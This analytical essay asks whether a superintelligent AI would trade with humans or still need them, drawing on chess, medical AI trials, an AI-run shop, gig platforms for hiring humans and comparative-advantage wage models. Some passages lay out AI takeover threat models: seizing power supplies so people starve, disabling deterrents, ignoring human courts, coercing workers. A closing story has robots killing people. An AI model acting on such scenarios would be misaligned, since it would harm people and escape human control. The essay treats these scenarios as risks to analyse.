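Between these extremes, their reasoning is similar to that behind the table for settlers. Suppose a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If instead the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 98%, and humans could bargain for at most the remaining 2%.

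Trade could still give a powerful AI a reason to leave people more resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need those chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take over the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". The AI is equally intelligent in both cases, but only in the second does keeping people alive use up the resource it lacks.

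They expect trade to be worthwhile for a long time, because an AI could ignore the losses from a war only if it could win quickly and with almost no risk. People could also make war more damaging to an AI. They suggest, for example, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt people, though an AI clever enough to plan a war would presumably try to disable the system first.

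They cite studies of human conflict to support the hope that trade will bring peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is little help in predicting what happens when one partner becomes overwhelmingly stronger than the other. When that happened in North America, trade didn't prevent dispossession.

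Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs might use their earnings to become that strong. If rights had only postponed a war, the war would then be worse for humans. They therefore propose attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons, with heavy penalties for even small violations.

Such duties would work only while humans could enforce them. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, the federal government didn't enforce it, and the Cherokees were expelled six years later. The Cherokees at least had a favourable ruling from the stronger side's own court. Humans facing a much stronger AI would have only human courts, which the AI could ignore.

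## Chess, medicine and AI laboratories: what people still add to machines

Grace expects people to keep some niche uses for a while after AI becomes powerful. Machines have already overtaken people at chess and some kinds of medical diagnosis, so we can look at what happened to people's role in those fields.

An AI may need a person because it lacks a skill or a body, or because human law requires a person. Better software would remove the need for human skill, and cheap, reliable robots would remove the need for human bodies. A legal requirement lasts until people change the law or an AI becomes strong enough to ignore it.

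### Chess after computers took the lead

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for some years afterwards a person with a computer could still do better than a computer alone. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any help they liked. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the machines to look very deeply into the right positions.

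The amateurs helped by knowing which positions were worth analyzing by machine, not by finding better moves than a grandmaster would. The machines of 2005 were not very good at judging which positions to analyze.

People still seemed to add something nine years later. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that teams of people and computers had won 53 games at a freestyle event that year, while computers playing alone had won 42. Those totals are weak evidence without the number of entrants of each kind.

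Correspondence chess is the best place to look for a human contribution today. Players have days to think about each move and are allowed to use chess programs, called engines. Before engines were strong, the best players won many games. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The article's author won a North American event with nine more wins than losses as late as 1996, when the engines on sale were too weak to affect play much.

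Jon Edwards of New Jersey won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship in October 2022. A commenter in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread on the US Chess forum, noticed that nobody in the final won or lost more than two games except the player who came last. The commenter checked a couple of that player's losses with an engine, found the final positions even, and guessed that he had lost for some other reason, so some of the wins in the final may have had little to do with chess.

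Draws become more common as players make fewer mistakes, even without engines at the board. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. A reader of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* asked in November 2025 why correspondence chess doesn't ban computers, since the engines play flawlessly.

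Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on their book's website. They write, without giving figures, that a person and an AI together play chess better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone.

The correspondence results fit the idea that people now add very little. If human ideas still mattered much, the players with the best ideas would win more often. But the results don't show that people make engines worse. A player who copies every move an engine recommends plays as well as the engine, so players can do worse only by overruling it wrongly. If they often did that, opponents using engines would beat them more often.

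Tournaments between engines don't settle the question either. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, 47% of the games were draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). That is a much lower share than in top correspondence chess, but the organisers chose the openings and the engines could hardly vary them. A fair test would match an engine against the same engine with a human partner. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about fast games, where nobody has time to check a hunch, but their claim is unproven for correspondence chess.

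### When a person makes the AI worse

Researchers have run that kind of test on many other tasks. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. People usually did better with the AI than without it. But on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

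Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to lose when the AI was better. Two of the experiments illustrate this:

| Share of answers correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone would judge 73 correctly, and people and the AI together would judge 69. People changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. With the birds, people knew enough to notice many of the AI's mistakes, and the AI helped with some of theirs.

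Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments also date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less well than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) supports this claim. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, typically scoring 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

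Later trials mostly had similar results, though some found no gap. In 2025 the same group published *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial found no sign that the doctors improved on GPT-4's own performance.

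Members of the public did much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who looked things up as they normally would. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from several suggestions, even though they and the chatbots both used fluent English.

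These trials used written cases rather than examinations of real people. Breast cancer screening is closer to everyday practice. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women. In one half, two radiologists read nearly every scan. In the other, an AI rated each scan's risk, and usually only the riskiest went to a second radiologist. The AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. A person still looked at every scan, so the trial can't show whether the AI would have done better or worse alone. But a hospital that used this method would need radiologists to spend far fewer hours reading scans.

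The bird experiment suggests that a less accurate partner can still be worth having because the two make different mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept for the sake of argument that a variety of perspectives helps, but reply that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing many different AI minds, which would also use much less energy than people. Their reply concerns the replacement condition, and whether that condition fails soon depends on how easily developers can build AIs that make different mistakes from one another.

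### What AI laboratories still need researchers for

AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research, and two have published figures on their progress.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

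Using a different measure, Anthropic said the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work.

Both companies produced their own figures, and both gain from appearing far ahead. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The two figures also measure different things, since a person could step in briefly on a task that the AI was leading.

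Even so, an AI that needs people's help with half of its successful tasks clearly benefits from that help. Most of it probably makes up for a lack of skill, so it will shrink as the systems improve. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities. They might keep that job after an AI could do it better, simply because the company belongs to them. A self-interested AI would have no reason to respect that arrangement once it no longer had to.

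### An AI that runs a shop

Physical work is different, because even a smarter program can't stack a shelf. In April 2026, Andon Market opened in San Francisco with an AI called Luna as its manager. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had signed a three-year lease, given Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

Luna, the AI that runs Andon Market, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired two full-time workers. One of them, Felix Johnson, answered an advertisement and had an interview over Zoom. He asked whether he would speak to a human at any stage, and Luna said no, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). At the company's AI-run café, the AI posted the advertisement, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and hired a barista, Fortune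 (2026) reports. Andon Market has staff "because Luna knew that she needed them," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*.

These are real jobs, and people did them because the AI had no body. But Luna also needed people for other reasons:

| What Luna lacked | What people did | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Reminded Luna of a policy it had written | Better memory |
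| A body | Staffed the shop and painted a mural | Cheap, reliable robots |
| Legal standing | Signed the lease and employed the staff | New laws, or an AI able to ignore them |

Luna, an AI store manager, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Months later, in August 2026, when one of the workers had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

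Luna had also forgotten to schedule anyone for opening day, and the shop had still not made a profit by August. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, so newer versions may soon stop forgetting things like this.

The shop doesn't quite fit the definition of an AI trading with people. The workers accept the deal and can refuse it, but the other party is Andon Labs, which employs them, guarantees their pay and owns the money. Luna manages the exchange but gains and loses nothing itself. The shop is better evidence that an AI can find people useful and give them clear instructions.

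### How many people have AIs hired?

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs and pay people to do them. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. But Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that anyone can sign up, and that the number of profiles doesn't show how many people have earned money.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. One listing can have places for hundreds of workers, for example when someone wants 500 people to follow a social media account.

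| RentAHuman, 20 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Places on offer | 12,049 |
| Applications | 50,953 |
| Places filled | 295 |
| Jobs marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed jobs with at least one place filled | 2 |

Workers almost certainly filled 295 places, or 2.4% of those on offer, with about 173 applications for each place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give 295 as the number of jobs, out of 303, that had at least some workers, but this must be a mistake because they also count 168 jobs as still open and 50 as cancelled. The totals don't show whether the workers got paid. One of the researchers applied for a job, did what it required and never heard back.

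They also don't show how many of the employers were AIs. Ninety-nine of the jobs came through channels designed for software, but people can use those channels too. In a later analysis of 779 jobs, 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an AI, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Nobody outside the company can check the labels. RentAHuman's founder said that people who use or manage AI agents post most of the jobs. Four people who had signed up told the newspaper *El País* that no AI had ever hired them.

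One completed job, posted by an artist, paid a worker $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job".

The number of people an AI has verifiably hired through RentAHuman may be zero, and the AI-run shop and café have hired only a handful. These low numbers don't show that AIs have little use for human bodies, because few AI agents have a budget or a reason to send somebody across town. Most of the exceptions belong to people who could arrange the errand themselves.

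Some of the jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar found were valuable only because of rules against machines. Posters wanted people to open accounts, lend their identity or pass on security codes. The four jobs that involved standing in as someone's identity had a median price of $60 an hour, the highest of any kind of abuse in the study. An AI could easily fill in the forms, but the poster, whether an AI or a person, was paying for someone who could pass as a genuine customer.

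The law creates a more basic need for people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that no legal system recognises an AI as a person who can hire anyone. RentAHuman's terms make an AI agent's human client responsible for what the agent does. But this need may be easier to get around than it sounds. The JURIST article notes that about forty years ago the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned that a company could one day lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. An AI that controlled such a company could sign leases in the company's name.

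### Tens of millions of workers

AI depends on people far more for its survival than for errands. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, writes that if every human suddenly died, self-sufficient AIs would have to keep the power stations running and repair the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power supplies. People currently do or supervise all of this.

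Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them. Fifty million people would be about 0.6% of the world's population, although those workers rely on many others for food, housing and everything else.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will need people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, and has written that it might come within five. Lee thinks the chance of it arriving within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

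Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to become common than people expect. Six years before the interview, he watched small robots deliver lunches on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks a humanoid robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would be useless however clever it was, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He also expects cheap specialised machines to do 99% of many jobs, with a person on site doing the rest. A mine in Chile, for example, might need a worker there for the last 1%.

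Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and she expects AI to fix that. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. In ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and have made 20 million in total, close to the number of workers Cotra thinks AI needs. But the comparison holds only if each robot can replace a person and lasts for years. If the robots wore out after a year, only about 10 million would be working at once. Lee accepts that production can grow predictably once a good design exists, but doubts that anyone has the design.

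Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those jobs because it would be profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would also take decades.

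Neither forecast rests on a model that anyone could check, and forecasters have a poor record on both robots and AI. But both forecasts allow for a period in which AI is very powerful and still needs people. That possibility matters to the argument between Bensinger and the commenter who thought people would be protected because AI depends on them. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work.

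Lee agrees that an AI could at some point run a whole society by having people wear cameras and telling them exactly what to do through earpieces. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. These people would be useful to the AI but might not be trading with it. They wouldn't need much expertise, because the AI would supply it, so anyone who refused would be easy to replace.

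Cotra argues that the number of people an AI needs matters a great deal. An AI would have trouble forcing a hundred million people across every country to work for it. If it needed only a thousand, it could threaten them or find volunteers. Dependence on people could therefore stop protecting humanity long before AI was fully self-sufficient.

### Checking the work and taking the blame

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people will stay valuable because, as AI makes work cheap to produce, people who can check it and answer for it if it goes wrong will be scarce. The cost of producing work falls as computers improve, but checking it takes human time, which can't grow nearly as fast. They point out that AI first became popular for things people can check in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code.

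The same gap gives companies a reason to skip the checks. Suppose an AI draws up a building plan for $1, an engineer charges $100 to check it, and one plan in a hundred contains a mistake that would cause $20,000 of damage. If the engineer would catch every mistake, each check prevents $200 of damage on average and is worth paying for. But if the company would have to pay for only a quarter of the damage, each check saves it an average of just $50, so it saves money by skipping them. Catalini and colleagues want laws that make companies pay for all the damage.

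Catalini and colleagues don't think people are guaranteed to keep the job of checking AI's work, and they call today's arrangement "dynamically unstable". People learn to check work by first doing the simpler parts of it, and AI is taking over those parts, so fewer people will become experts. The existing experts are also turning what they know into training data for their replacements. Companies will be tempted to use one AI to check another, which Catalini and colleagues warn creates false confidence because the two may share blind spots. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AIs could differ from each other more than people do, this reason to keep human checkers won't last either.

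A bigger problem with relying on this job to protect humanity from a superintelligence is that people check an AI's work to find out whether it did what people wanted. An AI that didn't care what people wanted might still need to know whether a bridge would stand up, but it wouldn't need a human's approval.

The usefulness of a person who takes the blame depends even more on human institutions. Someone who signs off on an AI's work is useful because a court can make that person pay. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts would remove part of the need for such a person too, because an AI with its own money could sign the lease on its shop and pay damages itself.

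## An economy in which machines can do every job

Andon Market hired staff because Luna has no body, and some of RentAHuman's customers wanted a person because only a person could pass an identity check. Many people who build AI think that if machines could do every job better than any human, including physical jobs, and no law barred them from any job, wages would fall below the cost of living. The economist Noah Smith thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs in that economy, many of them much like today's.

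### Why the better doctor might not see patients

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) describes a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire. He still pays a secretary to type, because he can't spend the same hour typing and making deals. Smith argues that AI has a similar limit in computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use. However fast factories make chips, computing power is finite at any moment, so somebody has to choose what to use it for. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people have limited time and AI has limited computing power.

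In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. But the same computing could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor has nothing else to do, society gets $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, society gets $2,200, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is the better doctor.

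Readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that no amount of AI would meet demand, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. He concluded that the cost of diverting AI to a minor job would keep rising.

This reply leaves out the cost of making more computing, which also affects its price. Suppose the computing for an extra appointment costs a clinic $700. The AI's appointment is then worth $300 more than it costs, and the human doctor can't compete even if she works for nothing. If the computing costs $900, she can compete, but only by charging less than $100. She can charge the full $200 only if the computing costs at least $1,000. Smith's conclusion therefore requires computing to stay expensive, which a finite supply doesn't guarantee.

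Smith republished the essay in 2026 and complained that most people had misread it as a promise. He had meant that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible if something limited the amount of AI without also limiting people.

People and computers both need energy, and farms and data centres both need land. Smith wrote that if owners of AI could turn more energy into more computing, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings".

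### Ten watts

Suppose an AI can use a kilowatt of computing to make 1,000 units of X or 100 units of Y in a day, and a person can make one unit of either. The AI gives up ten units of X for each unit of Y it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in Y. By making one unit of Y a day, the person frees 10 watts of computing, which the AI can use to make ten more units of X.

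An AI would gain from this if keeping the person alive took no resources. But a human body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. If that energy can go to computing instead of food, it will produce 10 units of Y a day, ten times what the person produces.

The person stays employed if nobody can divert their energy to the AI, perhaps because a law reserves it for people or because there are no spare chips to run on it. Feeding the person then takes nothing away from the AI, and the 10 watts are a pure gain.

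The person would also be worth feeding if the AI were bad enough at making Y:

| Units of Y per kilowatt of computing per day | Computing the person frees | Net gain from feeding the person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 W | −90 W |
| 20 | 50 W | −50 W |
| 10 | 100 W | 0 |
| 5 | 200 W | +100 W |

The break-even point is 10 units of Y. At that rate, 100 watts of computing makes one unit a day, as much as the person does.

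These figures don't include the energy lost in growing food. Suppose crops turn 1% of the sunlight on a field into food, which is a high estimate, and solar panels turn 20% of it into electricity. A field that feeds one person could instead power 2,000 watts of computing, which would lower the break-even point to half a unit of Y per kilowatt. Counting the energy used to heat the person's house would lower it further.

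*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has a similar gap in its cat-video example. The AI saves 10 joules by trading two hamburgers for a video instead of making one itself, but the person who makes the video uses 10,000 joules.

The person can go hungry even if nobody seizes the food. If people and AIs buy energy in the same market, 100 watts for a day will cost 100 units of X, because the energy could be used to make that much X. Nobody will pay more than 10 units of X for the person's unit of Y, because computing could make it for that price. The person has a job and a comparative advantage but earns only a tenth of the price of food.

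Smith gives two examples of markets that did something like this. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India, growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s.

### Newman's planetary overlord

Smith doubts that energy would be the only limit on AI. Under Rock's Law, a rule of thumb in the chip industry, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't changed much over time, so something else must be making the factories more expensive, and people don't need it for food or heat. He also expects most governments to step in before AI's demand for energy starves anyone.

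In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected that most jobs use up or put at risk something valuable besides the worker's time. A company won't let a human drive its delivery van if AI is a much safer driver. Suppose a human driver wrecks a $50,000 van once in every 1,000 trips and an AI never does. Each trip with the human costs an extra $50 on average, which could easily be more than the driver's pay for that trip.

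Newman also thought that explaining a job to a person would often take longer than having an AI do it, and that jobs might change too fast for people to retrain. Smith himself had raised the problem of retraining. He imagined AI taking over medicine for ten years and then moving on to something more valuable, by which time the medical schools would have withered.

One of Newman's readers defended Smith by arguing that AI would be needed for fusion power and curing diseases, so using it for ordinary work would cost a fortune and people would put up with human mistakes. As with the doctor, this argument holds only if nobody can cheaply add more computing.

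In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a set of emails from March 2024, Newman then put his main objection to Smith. He imagined a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth, and asked why it would feed and house people when it could put the same resources into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots, which would soon produce more than they took to build. If chips were scarce this year, he argued, that would be a reason to build more factories.

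Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. He said technology would determine whether the overlord could keep turning energy into computing. He also agreed with Newman that rising factory costs, known as Rock's Law, wouldn't stop the world from building more factories. These costs might therefore slow the overlord down, but they give people no lasting protection.

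Smith proposed "one simple super-regulation", a limit on the energy that goes to data centres. Alternatively, a country could nationalise its natural resources and pay everyone a share of the income, as Alaska does with its oil fund.

Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most points. People would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited how many resources could go into AI, though Newman didn't expect nature to do so. Without such a limit, people wouldn't need jobs if the wealth were shared. With neither a limit nor shared wealth, a large part of the population could end up destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind.

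People would then have to depend on politics, as Newman had warned. That could work in a country where people still make the laws. But a superintelligence that had taken control would be much more like a planetary overlord, which nobody regulates, than like a power company.

### A formula for wages

Economists have built models to work out more carefully what people would earn. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcasters Benzell and Fradkin introduced one of these models as a formal version of the ant argument. Some people think an AI would keep humans around because it would have better things to do with its own time, which could make even ants worth dealing with.

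The model comes from Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. Each kind of work takes a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of computing, which for physical work includes the energy to run machines. He assumes that the world's supply of computing grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay for labor and computing according to what each adds to output. Restrepo discloses that he has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

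He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from work it could grow without. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and doing science, while the other kind includes crafts and hospitality. He shows that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside them.

This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose theory implies that each side should specialise. But if people alone produced energy while computers did everything else, the supply of everything else would keep growing while energy stayed fixed, until it became worthwhile to have computers produce energy too. The computers are like a Freedonia that has grown so large that Sylvania can't bake or grill enough for it, so Freedonia makes both goods itself.

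From then on, a worker's wage is

W = A × CEU

where A is what one unit of computing adds to output, and CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the computing needed to replace the worker in the job where that takes the most. In the ten-watt example, replacing the person takes 10 watts in Y and only 1 watt in X, so the CEU is 10 watts. Each watt makes one unit of X a day, so the wage is 10 units of X. Someone doing work that computers leave to people, such as crafts, earns less than the formula gives, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate the work.

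Ten units of X is also the most anybody would pay the person, because an owner of computing who hires them gets 10 watts of computing in return, which makes 10 units of X. The person could make one unit of X alone, so any wage between 1 and 10 would benefit both sides. Restrepo's workers get the top of that range, so their employers gain nothing from hiring them.

In the long run, the owners of computing would earn the same if everyone else stopped working, which is what Restrepo's title refers to. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed." An AI that owned the computing might pay its workers what their work was worth and still have no economic reason to keep them alive.

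### How much of the economy would workers get?

Restrepo finds that workers' share of total income falls towards zero, because the number of workers stays fixed while computing power grows. He cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, that all the world's computers can do about 10²¹, and that they might one day do 10⁵⁴.

Eight billion brains would do at least 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as much as those computers. If replacing a worker took about as much computing as a brain does, and total computing doubled every year, computers would take at least 16 years to catch up. If the total reached 10⁵⁴, people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of it. But nobody knows how much computing it takes to replace a worker, and it could be far less than a brain does.

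A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what people produce today. If they would earn more there than outside it, they were being underpaid outside it.

However, the argument assumes that nothing is scarce except computing and labour. Restrepo points out that if production also needs other limited resources, the zone has to compete for them with the AGI economy, which is the problem Smith raises about energy. Restrepo thinks workers' losses would be limited, partly because AGI would also increase the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and income from land would still rise in total. But somebody who owns no land would not receive the land income, and could still end up worse off.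 In the ten-watt example, the rent on the power in the person's food is ten times the wage.

The model also casts doubt on Smith's claim that the cost of diverting AI to minor jobs rises without limit. If a shortage of computing limits automation, each extra unit becomes less valuable as the supply grows, until its value settles at A. Wages then stop rising too. In an extended version, where computers also do science and technology keeps improving, wages rise along with technology, even though workers' share of income still goes to zero. So Smith may be right that pay would keep rising, but more computing wouldn't be enough without better technology.

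### Models in which people keep a job

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. They compare a world in which human tasks can be endlessly complex with one in which the brain's finite capacity limits their complexity. According to Smith's summary of the results, wages can rise enormously if there are always a few tasks that only people can do. If machines eventually take over the last task, wages stay high until shortly before that and then collapse, though not to zero, because people go from complementing machines to being a poor substitute for them.

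High wages would therefore be an unreliable sign of safety for workers in that world, because wages might peak just before they fell. Restrepo's model has a similar drop if a lack of software limits automation. Workers whose skills are still scarce earn a premium, and they lose it at once when somebody automates the last task they can do. If a lack of computing power limits automation instead, the change is gradual.

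*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people could keep physical work for a long time, because moving around and handling things take far more computing than logic or mathematics. Restrepo's own model lets the computing needed for automation differ from task to task, although the paper describes it as assuming the same amount for every task. In the newer model, people keep physical work forever only if computing stops growing or machines can never do that work. Restrepo assumes neither is true, as does anyone who supposes that machines can do every job.

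Catalini and colleagues disagree with him about what limits growth. In their February 2026 model, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check what AI produces. Companies that run more and more AI without checking it get what the researchers call "counterfeit utility", which looks like output but depletes the economy's capital. On this view, adding computing won't make the economy grow reliably unless human oversight grows with it.

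If machines could do the checking with enough computing, though, it would be one more bottleneck for Restrepo's computers to take over.

### Krier's tool and Lermen's criticism

In late 2025 people had much the same argument about a small web tool. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, had built it to show how comparative advantage works. It divided tasks between ten humans and ten AIs, and the humans always had something useful to do, even if the AIs were far better at everything. In the version with the most capable AIs, the AIs did research while the humans made artisan furniture and gave therapy.

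Simon Lermen, who writes about the risks of AI, criticised the tool in a forum post. He thought people would take it as a reason not to worry about superintelligence. One of his objections was that companies don't have to stop at ten AIs, because they can keep building chips and running more copies. This is a strong objection. With exactly ten AIs, giving a person a job is the only way to free some of an AI's time. But if an eleventh AI costs less than feeding the ten people, adding it is the better way to get more work done.

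Lermen also pointed out that an AI has no use for handmade furniture or therapy, so people who provide them could sell only to other people. Even people who had something to sell an AI might not earn enough to pay for the food, space and oxygen they need. The AI could legally buy up land and other crucial resources, or cover the planet with power stations and data centres until people couldn't live on it.

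A reader replied that Krier was explicitly talking about AGI, not superintelligence. In a podcast interview, *Seb Krier on AGI the Coasean Singularity*, Krier described AGI as something like a system that does most of the standard cognitive tasks people do. Such a system would still leave people with physical jobs and some mental ones. Lermen answered that the tool also had a section on superintelligence, though he admitted that an AI had written much of the code and he couldn't tell which parts were Krier's own idea.

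Krier also said that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure human flourishing, and that people would need other mechanisms for that. He and Lermen therefore disagreed much less than the criticism suggested. They still disagreed about whether the principle is worth discussing at all once AI is far more capable than people. Lermen thought it didn't apply in any meaningful sense.

Another forum writer thought Lermen was disputing the wrong point. This writer argued that comparative advantage almost always applies in theory, but that it shows who should do which task, not what anyone will earn. About a billion people in Africa, 78% of the population, can't afford a healthy diet today, though all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

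Both critics can be right. The theory applies if people can make even a little of something an AI wants, though the pay may still be too low to live on. It doesn't apply if they can make nothing the AI wants, because then they have nothing to trade with it.

### Sausages from Mars

Just before Lermen's post appeared, Yudkowsky published a short story about the same mistake. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player called Mr. Humman loses badly to a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, and then offers to team up with him. Humman believes Ricardo's law proves that any player would do better with his help.

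A young woman called Tessa explains that the law ignores the cost of doing business. Two countries can gain by trading sausages for buns, but not if one is on Mars and the rocket fuel costs more than the food. It is also not worth buying sausages if some are rotten and the buyer has to check every one. Assi would take longer to explain a chess question to Humman than to answer it himself, and would then have to check Humman's answer.

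In the ten-watt example, the AI gains from hiring the person only if it spends less than 10 watts' worth of computing a day on explaining the job and checking the result. If the AI became ten times better at making Y, the limit would fall to one watt.

But chess makes Yudkowsky's case look stronger than it would for most work, because a player's thinking about a position is hard to divide into questions for someone else. A wall or a haircut is much easier to hand over, and Luna could commission a mural without explaining every brushstroke.

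Tessa adds that people would probably find jobs for ants that could talk and were reliable enough, but she thinks this is only because human engineers can't build better ants that don't need paying. She agrees with Grace about ants, but expects that a superintelligence could build better replacements for people that don't need paying. Humman is still describing how much he has to offer when two robots the size of mosquitoes kill him and Tessa.

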